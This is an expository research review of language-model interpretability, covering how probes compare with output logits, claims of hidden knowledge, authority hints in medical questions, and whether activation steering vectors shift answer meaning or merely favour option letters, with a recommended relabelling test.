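The output direction can miss information that a probe finds. Suppose the activations are $(3, 1)$ for every valid conclusion and $(3, -1)$ for every invalid one, and the margin equals the first coordinate. The margin is then 3 on every question, so no threshold on it can separate valid conclusions from invalid ones, while a probe that uses the second coordinate classifies them all correctly.

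An answer should leave out most of what the activations contain. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was there. Probes could recover almost everything about the scene from the activations, including the colours of objects the question didn't mention. The "Yes" and "No" logits mostly kept information that could change the answer, such as whether noise had degraded the picture. A large gap between what a probe recovers and what the margin reflects therefore points to a fault only if the question calls for the information the probe recovers.

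In the logic problems, the small model fails mostly because of the threshold, though the output direction also misses a modest amount of information. To check that the comparison doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere, Villuri and colleagues built a second task. An ant follows moves on a grid, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone doesn't reveal the answer, and a probe given only the position scored 0.500.

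Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of two or three steps, its margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. On paths of four to six steps, the figures were 0.538 and 0.581, so the probe found little. The longer paths are a good check against false alarms, and it makes sense that a small model loses track of them, but the low probe score there rules out only information that a linear probe can read. The tests also never produced a clear case of information missed by the output direction, which would require a strong probe and a margin at chance. The short paths come closest, but the probe is mediocre on them.

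### The dispute over hidden knowledge

The larger claim is that language models encode more knowledge than their answers show. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B-Instruct write 30 free-text answers to each question in three sets, on trivia, gender-biased pronouns and mathematics. They trained a probe to detect errors from the activations at the words that state the answer, and used it to choose one of the 30 answers. Accuracy rose on all three sets. The gain was 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error, including on questions that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right.

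Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a definition. For each question they take all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer and calculate

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher average $K$ than any score computed from its output probabilities. The test covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, each with 1,000 sampled answers, plus the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. The three output scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct.

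One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model code with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never wrote "Volvo Buses". The output scores ranked between 25 and 62.5 percent of the pairs correctly, while a linear probe ranked all of them correctly. Averaged over three models, the probe's $K$ was 40 percent higher than that of the best output score, with a lead ranging from 14 percent for Llama 3 8B to 57 percent for Gemma. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

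Villuri and colleagues object that a probe on written answers may detect only what is already visible in the text. They had models write the conclusions of logic problems instead of judging them, and compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as length and completeness. For the 4B model under strict grading, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise from the text alone. Grading by keywords made the probe look better than it was, because a keyword grade depends on how the answer is worded.

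This is a serious problem for Orgad and colleagues' design. They graded most of their question sets with simple rules, and their probes rarely did better than the output logits when applied to a different set. But Villuri and colleagues ran their comparison on their own logic problems, where fragments were common, so they haven't shown that visible features explain the earlier results.

The objection is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues. Their candidate answers to each question are mostly short names, and a language model grades them against the known answer, so length or completeness should be a much weaker clue to which name is right. The threshold account doesn't apply to them either, because $K$ compares answers with each other and a constant offset cancels. A more plausible worry is that they trained the probe on labelled answers to the same four kinds of question but did not train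 the output scores. Giving the output scores some training, and adding a baseline built from the wording of the answers, would show how much of the 40 percent remains. For now, the claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits is well supported for YES/NO logic problems but open for factual recall.

For lettered questions, the gap depends heavily on the question set. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to predict the right option from the last token of the prompt. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

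| Question set | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 54.7% | 54.9% |

Park and colleagues attribute the gap to information missing from the output direction. They trained a second probe to predict which option the model will choose, and in late layers its directions were almost at right angles to the first probe's. These angles may overstate the difference between the two signals, because probes with very different weights can still give similar outputs if the activations vary mainly along a few directions. By the paper's other measure of similarity, the two signals overlapped well above chance.

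On the sets with large gaps, a trained probe can also use something besides the model's knowledge. "Can't tell" is the right answer to about half of the BBQ questions, and Llama chose it on only 13 to 27 percent of those. A probe trained on BBQ can learn how often that option is right. Adding a constant to the option's score would test whether the model fails because of another miscalibrated threshold.

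On TruthfulQA, a classifier can often tell right answers from wrong ones by their wording alone. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.715 on the two-option version for a classifier that used six features, including negation, hedging and length, and never saw the question. On HaluEval QA, a set of true and invented answers, the same features reached 0.973, mostly because the invented answers are much longer. Park and colleagues used four options, so the TruthfulQA figure doesn't carry over exactly, but their probe could have learned the same cues.

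They also changed the activations so that the model's choice followed the first probe, which raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to as much as 73.5 percent. This shows that activations in the layers they changed can control the answer, but not that the model already had the knowledge, because the same procedure would make the choice follow a surface cue just as effectively.

### Authority hints and "erased" answers

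Joswin and colleagues make the stronger claim that a misleading hint erases the right answer from the activations. They used four-option questions from US medical licensing exams. After the options they added a line such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B", where B was wrong, and took the model's most probable letter as its answer. Accuracy fell to 15 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 29 percent for Qwen3-8B and 34 percent for Gemma 2 9B. The same hint lowered accuracy less when it came from a medical student. They say these figures cover only questions the model first got right, but they also report a baseline of roughly 60 percent, which would have to be 100 percent on such questions.

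Joswin and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the correct letter from activations recorded without a hint, then applied them to activations recorded with the physician's hint. On questions where Gemma switched to the hinted answer, the probes' accuracy fell from over 90 percent to about 5 percent, starting around layer 28, but it remained almost perfect on questions where Gemma kept its answer. They conclude that the hint erases the correct answer and doesn't merely reorganise it.

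Guessing among four letters would give 25 percent, so 5 percent is too low for a probe that has only lost its signal. A probe that is wrong this consistently must be picking up something that points to another option, and the paper says at one point that the hinted answer has displaced the correct one. Displacement fits the low score, but it isn't the same as erasure, because the correct answer could still be present along some direction that a probe trained without hints never needed.

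The probe may also have learned to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one. On questions that the model gets right without a hint, the two are the same letter, so a probe trained largely on such questions could learn either. If it learned the model's answer, its accuracy would be close to zero where the model switched to the hinted answer and close to 100 percent where it didn't. Joswin and colleagues found nearly this pattern, which would then show only that late activations predict the model's answer. A second probe trained to predict the model's choice, like the one that Park and colleagues used, would help to distinguish the two explanations on questions that the model gets wrong without a hint.

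There are two reasons to doubt that the information is gone from the model as a whole. First, the hint comes after the question and the options, so it can't change the activations at those earlier tokens, and Wong and colleagues could decode the right option from those positions in other fixed-choice prompts. Second, in one printed example about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma still wrote in its reasoning that the patient's urine would be acidic and low in bicarbonate, even with the hint. It then chose the hinted option, which lists high bicarbonate.

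The results with hint vectors are ambiguous too. Adding a question's own vector reproduced most of the switches, but adding the average of all the vectors reproduced at most 7 percent, no more than a random vector did. Joswin and colleagues infer that the signal depends on each question's content. But if the wrong hints name different letters, vectors that favour B and vectors that favour D would partly cancel in the average. Averaging the vectors separately for each hinted letter would test this explanation.

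A direct test of erasure would train a new probe on activations recorded with the hint and test it on other questions where the model switched. The baseline is 33 percent rather than 25 because the hint is always wrong, so a probe could exclude the hinted letter without any medical information. If the new probe clearly beat this baseline, the correct answer would still be in the activations. If it didn't, erasure at that position would become more likely, although the activations at the options would remain untouched.

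## Whether steering moves the meaning or the letter

Joswin and colleagues' hint vectors may have cancelled out when averaged because they favoured different letters. If the answer that shows a behaviour usually has the same letter, averaging instead preserves the preference for that letter, and a vector meant to steer the behaviour also steers the model towards the letter.

### How a letter gets into a steering vector

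Contrastive activation addition builds its vector from two-option questions. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, take a question such as whether the model consents to speaking less formally, with the options (A) Yes and (B) No. They make two copies, append the letter of the corrigible answer to one and the other letter to the other, and record the activations at the appended letter. The vector is the average difference over 290 to 1,000 questions per behaviour:

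$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,c^+,\,c^-) \in D} \left[a_L(x, c^+) - a_L(x, c^-)\right],$$

where $x$ is the question, $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the two letters and $a_L$ is the activation vector at layer $L$. To steer, they add a multiple of $v$ at every position after the prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible option from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The test used 50 new questions in the same format. The team also chose the layer on those questions, so the effects are probably somewhat overstated.

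Panickssery and colleagues reason that the two copies differ only in the answer, so everything unrelated to the behaviour cancels. But the copies also differ in the letter. Suppose one pair's difference is $b + \ell$ when the behaviour is at A and $b - \ell$ when it is at B, where $b$ belongs to the behaviour and $\ell$ to the letter. If the behaviour is at A in a share $s$ of the questions, the average is

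$$v = b + (2s - 1)\,\ell.$$

$\ell$ cancels out if the letters are balanced, but $0.6\,\ell$ remains if the answer showing the behaviour is A in 80 percent of the questions. On test questions with the same imbalance, both $\ell$ and $b$ will raise the score, so the score can't be used to separate their effects.

Inference-time intervention changes the outputs of individual attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) paired each TruthfulQA question with its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs, and trained a linear probe on the last-token activations of every head in LLaMA-7B. They kept the 48 heads whose probes best separated true from false answers. While the model answered, they shifted the output of each chosen head by $\alpha \sigma \theta$. The direction $\theta$ runs from the average false activation to the average true one,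 $\sigma$ is the spread of activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift.

Li and colleagues built and tested their directions on the text of the answers, so the directions could not encode option letters. Steering with these directions raised the share of questions on which a true answer was the most probable from 25.7 to 28.8 percent, compared with 25.8 percent for a random direction. A direction built from activations at the end of a lettered prompt could encode the letter.

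### The same vector with relabelled answers

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* separates steering's effect on the letter from its effect on the meaning by keeping the vector fixed and changing the answer encoding, the assignment of meanings to letters, words and positions in the answer list. Its main questions come from NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected for the chef.

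The team built a vector for each of three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, normal to expected) from up to 2,048 pairs of such situations. They took the activations at the end of "Answer:", without appending a letter. The vector can still encode the letter, because the model is about to answer, for example, C for one situation and A for the other. A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so the difference between letters did not average out across pairs.

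Now suppose the experimenter adds the taboo-to-expected vector to a prompt where A means expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector that follows the meaning should favour A, while one that follows the old letter should favour C. With $\Delta s$ for the change in a letter's log-probability under steering, the two effects are

$$E_{\text{meaning}} = \Delta s(A) - \Delta s(B), \qquad E_{\text{old letter}} = \Delta s(C) - \Delta s(A).$$

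In general, the meaning effect compares the letters that now stand for the target and the source (here expected and taboo), and the old-letter effect compares the letters that stood for them when the team built the vector. These are the results on 1,536 test pairs, averaged over Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all instruction-tuned, after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length:

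| A | B | C | Old-letter effect | Meaning effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| taboo | normal | expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected | taboo | normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal | expected | taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal | taboo | expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo | expected | normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected | normal | taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original labels, the vector multiplies the odds of the target over the source by about 100 ($e^{4.63}$). After relabelling, most of the effect stays with the old letters, so an experimenter who tested only the original labels would overstate the vector's control over social judgement. These figures measure changes in scores, not how many answers flipped.

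A vector that acts only on letters can have a negative meaning effect, so the negative meaning effects don't mean that the vector pushes the model away from the intended judgement. In the example above, a vector that only raised C by 2 and lowered A by 2 would have an old-letter effect of 4 and a meaning effect of −2, because "expected" is now option A.

Averaging over all six rows removes this overlap. Each meaning appears at each letter twice, so a pure letter preference adds nothing to the average meaning effect, and vice versa. The average effects are about 3.6 for the old letter and 1.0 for the meaning. Their sum, 4.6, is almost exactly the effect under the original labels, so adding the two effects describes the data well. By this estimate, nearly four fifths of the original effect was a preference for a letter and about a fifth followed the meaning.

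The team also applied a version of inference-time intervention at the end of the same lettered prompts. It kept only the three models in which the method worked on validation questions, which excluded Llama. The effect was 7.54 under the original labels. After relabelling, the old-letter effect ranged from 6.26 to 7.34 and the meaning effect from −3.05 to 1.71. Averaged over the six encodings, the old-letter effect was about 6.7 and the meaning effect about 0.6, so the letter accounted for an even larger share.

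### Letter or row

In these tests, A was always the first row of the list and C the last, so a preference for the last row would have looked like a preference for C. To separate the effect of the symbol from that of its position, the team combined the six assignments of meanings with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), which gave 108 versions of each question. X and 1 correspond to A, and Z and 3 to C.

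Suppose X means expected, Y taboo and Z normal, and the rows appear in the order Z, X, Y. If the taboo-to-expected vector acts on meaning, it favours X over Y. If it acts on the old letters, it favours Z over X, and if it acts on the old row positions, it favours Y, now last, over Z, now first.

| Model | Meaning | Old letter or counterpart | Old row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
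| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The effect of steering follows the old letter more than the old row in all four models, and more than the meaning in every model but Qwen. Qwen's largest effect follows the meaning, and its row effect is by far the largest of any model, so its vector affects meaning, letter and row.

Much of the old-letter effect is specific to the characters A, B and C. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers, and in Gemma from 3.36 to 0.28 and 0.42. In Qwen it fell less with X/Y/Z, from 2.66 to 1.55, but dropped to 0.43 with numbers.

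The old letter was ahead by 0.58 over the full set of pairs, and still by 0.43 on the pairs that a model answered correctly under all six letter assignments. The second comparison matters because the models might have fallen back on letters when they couldn't answer correctly. Without steering, they averaged only 47 to 51 percent under the six assignments, where guessing would score 33 percent.

### Depth, position and the letter subspace

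The main tests steer about three quarters of the way through each model. The team repeated the relabelling at four depths with vectors of equal length. These results use the difference in probability between two options, after renormalising over the three letters:

| Depth | Old-letter effect | Lead of old letter over meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | +0.098 |
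| 75% | 0.215 | +0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | +0.208 |

Steering halfway through the layers moves the meaning more than the letter. Steering in later layers moves the letter more, and this change comes earlier in Llama and Mistral than in Qwen and Gemma. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that late layers track the letter near the end of the prompt. Experimenters who try every layer and keep the one with the largest effect under the original labels would choose 75 percent depth here (0.305, compared with 0.238 at 50 percent), where the letter's lead over the meaning is also largest.

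Taking the vector from the end of the scenario, before the model has read the question and the options, cut the old-letter effect from 0.218 to 0.004, but the meaning effect was also tiny, at 0.007. Making the vector longer or adding it at the position it came from didn't restore the old-letter effect. So this vector contained no letter preference, but it didn't steer the judgement either. Information about the scenario may still be present at that point in a form that adding a constant vector doesn't use.

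To find which part of the vector does the work, the team computed the gradient of each difference between two letters' logits,

$$g = \nabla_h \left[z(o_a) - z(o_b)\right],$$

which is the direction in which a small change to the activations most favours letter $o_a$ over $o_b$. They collected these gradients over many training prompts and used a singular value decomposition to find the 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model, that capture at least 90 percent of them on other prompts. With those directions as the columns of $U$, the steering vector splits into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it:

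$$v_{\text{in}} = UU^\top v, \qquad v_{\text{out}} = v - UU^\top v.$$

| What is added | Share of squared length | Old-letter effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole vector | 100% | 0.215 |
| Part inside the subspace | 15.4% | 0.207 |
| Part outside | 84.6% | 0.002 |
| Part outside, lengthened to match the whole | – | 0.003 |
| Random direction inside, as long as the real part inside | – | 0.009 |

The part of the steering vector that lies in the span of the letter-score gradients keeps 96.3 percent of the effect. This is partly true by construction. To first order, adding a vector $v$ changes the difference between two letters' scores by $g^\top v$, where $g$ is the gradient of that difference, so any part of $v$ at right angles to all the gradients has no effect on the choice of letter. A vector that moved the meaning would also have to act through the letters' scores, so the 96.3 percent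 figure alone can't show whether steering moves the meaning or the letter.

The result shows that most of the vector has little effect at this point in the model. The part outside the subspace isn't a suppressed meaning signal, since its effect on meaning was only 0.006. Random directions inside the subspace changed the answer probabilities almost as much as the vector's own part there did, but they had little consistent effect on the old letters.

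A vector built only from the average gradient had an old-letter effect of 0.417, nearly twice that of the steering vector at the same length. The gradient vector was designed only to change letter scores, so a larger effect than random directions have under the original labels can't show that a vector represents social norms.

### Where the meaning wins

The team repeated the relabelling on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In Qwen, as on NormBank, the meaning was ahead. It led under all five new assignments, by 1.97 on average. The old letter led in the other three models, by 3.09 in Gemma, 2.65 in Mistral and 1.27 in Llama, and it was ahead under all five assignments when averaged over the four models.

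Qwen may be better at using new labels. It passed every check of whether it could match each symbol to its meaning, and its accuracy on MNLI reached 83 percent under one assignment, while Mistral's never exceeded 45 percent. Gemma's results count against this explanation. Gemma also passed every check and scored 64 to 67 percent on MNLI, yet it had the largest preference for the old letter.

On Social Chemistry 101, where models call an action bad, ok or good, the overall pattern reverses. Steering had a larger effect on the meaning than on the old letter under all five new letter assignments. The effects in probability ranged from 0.067 to 0.196 for the meaning and from −0.023 to 0.102 for the old letter. Individual models differed, and under one assignment the effect was larger for the letter in two of the four.

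Depth may explain this reversal better than the task does. For Social Chemistry, the team steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma about halfway through their layers, and steering at that depth also moved the meaning more than the letter on NormBank. The team steered Qwen at the same layer for both datasets, but steering still moved the meaning more on Social Chemistry. The team also built the Social Chemistry vectors from unmatched actions and used a different steering strength, so only a test at the same depth on both datasets would show whether depth caused the reversal.

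Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors also follow the meaning, at least for hallucination and refusal. When the team swapped the letters of the two options on Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat, these vectors kept 94 to 110 percent of their effect on the intended option. A vector tied to the old letter would have pushed towards the other option. The formula for $v$ predicts this result if the behaviour was at A in some questions and at B in others. Panickssery and colleagues also found their largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model, well before the depth at which the letter began to matter more than the meaning on NormBank. The same study's free-text tests found no increase in refusal, so a vector that follows an option's meaning doesn't necessarily change the behaviour outside multiple-choice questions.

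The NormBank result therefore applies only to vectors built with fixed labels and added late in the model, not to contrastive activation addition in general.

### Does the weight on the output token explain it?

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, comes to a related conclusion from prompts without lettered options. The model completes a sentence with one of two words, such as "Europe" or "Asia", and Billa adds the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt. To see which words this vector $d$ favours, he passes it through the model's own output step:

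$$C(d) = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d),$$

where $W_U$ has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The weight this gives the target word had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the increase in the word's probability, in three models.

A different measure predicted steering success better. Billa applied the output step to the activations at each layer and calculated the share of cases in which the right word ranked first. The highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect in five models, each tested on 23 or 24 concepts. Concepts with both a share and a steering effect near zero inflate these correlations. Among concepts with a share above 10 percent, the correlation was 0.52 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B.

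Whether a concept could be decoded did not predict whether it could be steered. In Gemma-2-2B, probes were over 93 percent accurate at every layer, but adding the vector at early layers had no effect. For odd and even numbers, the output step put the right word first on 27 percent of prompts, but the target word ranked below 13,000th in $C(d)$, and steering had almost no effect.

These results support the view that a vector added late works largely by making particular tokens more likely, and those tokens are letters when the answer is a letter. But Billa's tests can't show whether the vector acts on the token or the meaning, because he didn't relabel the answers, and either effect would make the word "Europe" more likely.

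The NormBank experiments tested the output weights more directly by adding the difference between the rows of $W_U$ for the target and source letters, scaled to the length of the steering vector. This difference vector had an old-letter effect of 0.152, compared with 0.215 for the steering vector and 0.417 for the average gradient, which also reflects the remaining layers. The output weights can therefore produce the pattern, but the layers between the steered layer and the output also affect it.

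This account fits less well in the middle of a model. For Billa's five main groups of factual and word tasks, the right word never ranked first in any of the first 16 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, and steering at the middle layer had almost no effect. By contrast, Panickssery and colleagues' layer-13 vector steered behaviour well in the middle of the model and lost much of its effect when they added it at about layer 17 or later. Vectors for broad behaviours may therefore act on something that later layers still have to turn into an answer.

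### Building a vector without the letter

The most direct remedy is to vary the labels while building the vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* averaged the vectors from all six assignments and rescaled the result to the original length. Over the 108 versions, this turned a lead of 0.58 for the old letter into a lead of 0.96 for the meaning. Llama and Gemma switched to following the meaning, while Mistral still slightly favoured the letter. The effect under the original labels fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so a researcher who judged the vectors by that score alone would discard the better one. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly averaged its contrasts over both orders of the options in two-option questions.

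Label information can also end up in a steering vector when a researcher subtracts activations on questions the model got wrong from those on questions it got right. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that if the errors fall mostly on one class, say contradictions, the resulting vector is close to "entailment minus contradiction". It suggests balancing the classes, swapping the labels, or removing the output directions from the vector. Removal looks the least promising, because on NormBank the part of the vector outside the letter subspace hardly steered at all.

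Scoring the words "taboo" and "expected" instead of letters doesn't show whether steering changes the model's judgement either, because a vector can raise the score just by making one word more likely. The balanced vector raised the target word relative to the source word by 3.91, and the original vector raised it by 2.85. But a vector built from a prompt that stated only the label, with no scenario, raised it by 2.62.

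Steering that follows the meaning still doesn't improve the models' judgement, because the vector pushes every situation towards "expected", whether or not it should. On 1,532 matched pairs, neither the original nor the balanced vector made the models better at telling which of two situations had the higher label.

### How to run the relabelling test

1. Build the vector on training questions and choose the layer, position and strength on validation questions. Then fix all of them. Keep related questions, such as several about cooking on a boat, in the same split.
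2. Write every test question under each assignment of meanings to letters: two versions for two options, six for three. If possible, vary the row order and the symbols independently.
3. Check that the unsteered model can use the new labels. The NormBank team asked nine questions per assignment, such as "Which identifier means taboo?", and required eight right answers. They also checked that accuracy on the real questions stayed above chance.
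4. Run each version with and without the vector, and record the score of every option as well as the chosen answer. Do the same with several random directions of equal length, and subtract their average effect separately for each version, since some may be easier to disturb than others.
5. Calculate the meaning effect and the old-letter effect for each question. With two options, let $E_1$ be the change in the margin towards the intended answer in the original version and $E_2$ the same change after exchanging the letters. Then

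$$\text{meaning} = \frac{E_1 + E_2}{2}, \qquad \text{old letter} = \frac{E_1 - E_2}{2}.$$

If $E_1 = 3$ and $E_2 = -1$, the meaning part is 1 and the letter part is 2. Both should be calculated separately for questions where the intended answer was first at A and those where it was at B, because a general preference for A cancels over a balanced set. With three or more options, averaging each effect over all the assignments, including the original one, keeps a letter preference from distorting the meaning effect. A report should give results for each model and assignment, because the overall average would have hidden Qwen's result, and should include how many answers flipped in each version alongside the changes in score. Intervals should come from resampling whole groups of related questions, which on NormBank made them 9 to 30 percent wider than resampling single pairs did. If the old letter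 dominates, researchers can rebuild the vector with varied labels or try an earlier layer, then repeat the test on questions that played no part in that choice.

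## Whether multiple-choice effects carry over to free text and other tasks

People who steer a model to be less sycophantic usually want it to write less sycophantic replies, so a steering vector also has to work when the prompt contains no answer options.

### The case for multiple choice as a stand-in

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of two-option questions and measured the margin between the logits for A and B. They accept that free text is what ultimately matters, but they give three reasons to trust the margin. First, A and B consistently had the two highest logits, so the models were answering in the expected form. Second, earlier work had found that multiple-choice and free-text scores are generally correlated. Third, earlier work had also found that when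 a reply begins with A or B, the text after the letter usually agrees with that option, which Tan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the answer is determined at the letter.

The last reason is weaker than it looks, because a vector that only raised the logit of A would also pass this check. The text after the letter answers the same prompt, which still contains both options, and a model that has just written "A" will tend to continue with text that supports option A, whatever caused it to write the letter.

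Some of Tan and colleagues' results also depend on the two-option format. Although they balanced the letters when they built the vectors, steering worked better on some question sets when the intended answer was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B. It also tended to work better when the intended answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". On several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the questions. Free-text replies have no answer letters to favour, so the size of a multiple-choice effect may be a poor predictor of the effect on free text.

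Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared four ways of building a steering vector in both multiple choice and free text, using seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. One method uses the average difference, as in contrastive activation addition. Two use principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and the fourth uses the weights of a classifier. In multiple choice, the average difference did best on all seven behaviours. For free text, Im and Li removed the options from the prompt and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 10. The average difference came first on four behaviours and second to the classifier on the other three. Im and Li conclude that their findings generalise to free text.

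The rankings are similar, but the classifier's leads were much larger than its deficits. On corrigibility, the gap in ratings between adding and subtracting the classifier's vector was 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the average difference. Over all seven behaviours, the classifier's mean gap was 1.65 points, compared with 1.09. A researcher who chose the method with the largest mean effect would therefore choose a different method in each format.

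The results also allow a comparison between behaviours. For the average-difference vector, these are the gaps between adding and subtracting it:

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, probability of the target answer | Free text, rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 64.3 points | 0.40 |
| Corrigibility | 61.4 points | 2.28 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 55.0 points | 0.22 |
| Self-awareness | 50.4 points | 0.76 |
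| Survival instinct | 39.6 points | 0.89 |
| Wealth seeking | 35.6 points | 0.44 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 33.2 points | 2.66 |

Across the seven behaviours, the rank correlation between multiple-choice and free-text effects is −0.46. Refusal has the largest effect in multiple choice but the second smallest in free text, and one-boxing goes from smallest to largest. With only seven behaviours, the negative correlation could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that a large multiple-choice effect predicts a large free-text one.

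The multiple-choice and free-text results are only loosely comparable, because Im and Li tuned the steering strength for each behaviour in multiple choice but not in free text. They also built new vectors for the free-text test, using written-out answers instead of letters, so they tested no vector in both formats.

Pres and colleagues proposed stricter criteria in 2024. As *What Does Activation Steering Control?* summarises them, an evaluation should use contexts that match the intended task, account for the model's likelihoods, allow standardised comparisons and include explicit baselines. A two-option test can meet the last three criteria, but its context doesn't match the intended task whenever the aim is to change what the model writes.

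### The same vectors with and without options

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* comes closer to a direct comparison. The team applied the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had built for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat, in both multiple-choice and free-text formats. For free text, each model answered 153 published questions with the vector subtracted, with no vector, and with the vector added, giving 918 replies in total. Three language models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) rated every reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and the team used the median rating.

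| Behaviour | Model | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in free-text score | 95 percent interval for free text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 | 1.66 to 3.82 |
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 | −0.65 to 1.24 |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.44 |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 | −0.96 to 0.04 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 | −0.04 to 1.13 |
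| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 | 1.00 to 2.55 |

Averaged over the two models, the reported free-text changes are +1.60 for hallucination, −0.13 for refusal and +1.11 for sycophancy. (The two hallucination figures in the table average 1.51, so the paper's numbers don't quite agree.)

Refusal is the clearest case of a multiple-choice effect that didn't carry over to free text. Steering raised the margin by 3.28 on average, which multiplies the odds of the refusing option by about 27, but the written replies contained no more refusal than before. Weak steering can't be the reason, because the team doubled the vector's strength for the free-text test. GPT-5.1's average change on refusal was zero with an interval of zero width, which suggests that its scores didn't change on any question. If most replies were already clear refusals or clear compliance, a push towards refusal may not have been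 enough to change them, just as an ablation may not change a multiple-choice answer when the margin is large.

For sycophancy, the average multiple-choice margin fell by 0.48 while the free-text score rose, but neither model clearly shows both changes. The fall is reliable only in the 13B model, and the rise is reliable only in the 7B model. A safer conclusion than a reversal is that the multiple-choice test missed an effect that appeared in free text, at least in the 7B model.

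These findings depend on the judges' scores, so the team checked those scores against human ratings. Two volunteers rated 180 of the replies without knowing the model, the steering setting or the judges' scores. On the 17 replies where the volunteers differed by three points or more, one of the paper's authors decided the final score, also without that information. The judges' median score correlated with the final human scores at 0.927 and was within one point of them on 81.7 percent of replies.

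Agreement was weaker for refusal, where the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.649 with the human scores, compared with 0.966 for hallucination. The judges were therefore least reliable on refusal, the behaviour with the most striking result. For steering, agreement between judges and people on the changes in scores matters more than agreement on individual replies. Across 12 combinations of model, behaviour and steering setting, the changes measured by judges and people had a correlation of 0.887 and the same sign in 10. Some disagreement over the sign is expected, because each combination had only ten questions.

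### How far a model can be steered within a budget

A steering vector can also change the target behaviour while damaging the model's other abilities. Raj sets a limit on that damage before choosing how strongly to steer. The study tests Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward and coordination with other AIs. Raj first picks a layer based on how steering there affects answers to two-option questions about the behaviour. The chosen layers are near the middle of the three 32-layer models and somewhat later in Qwen.

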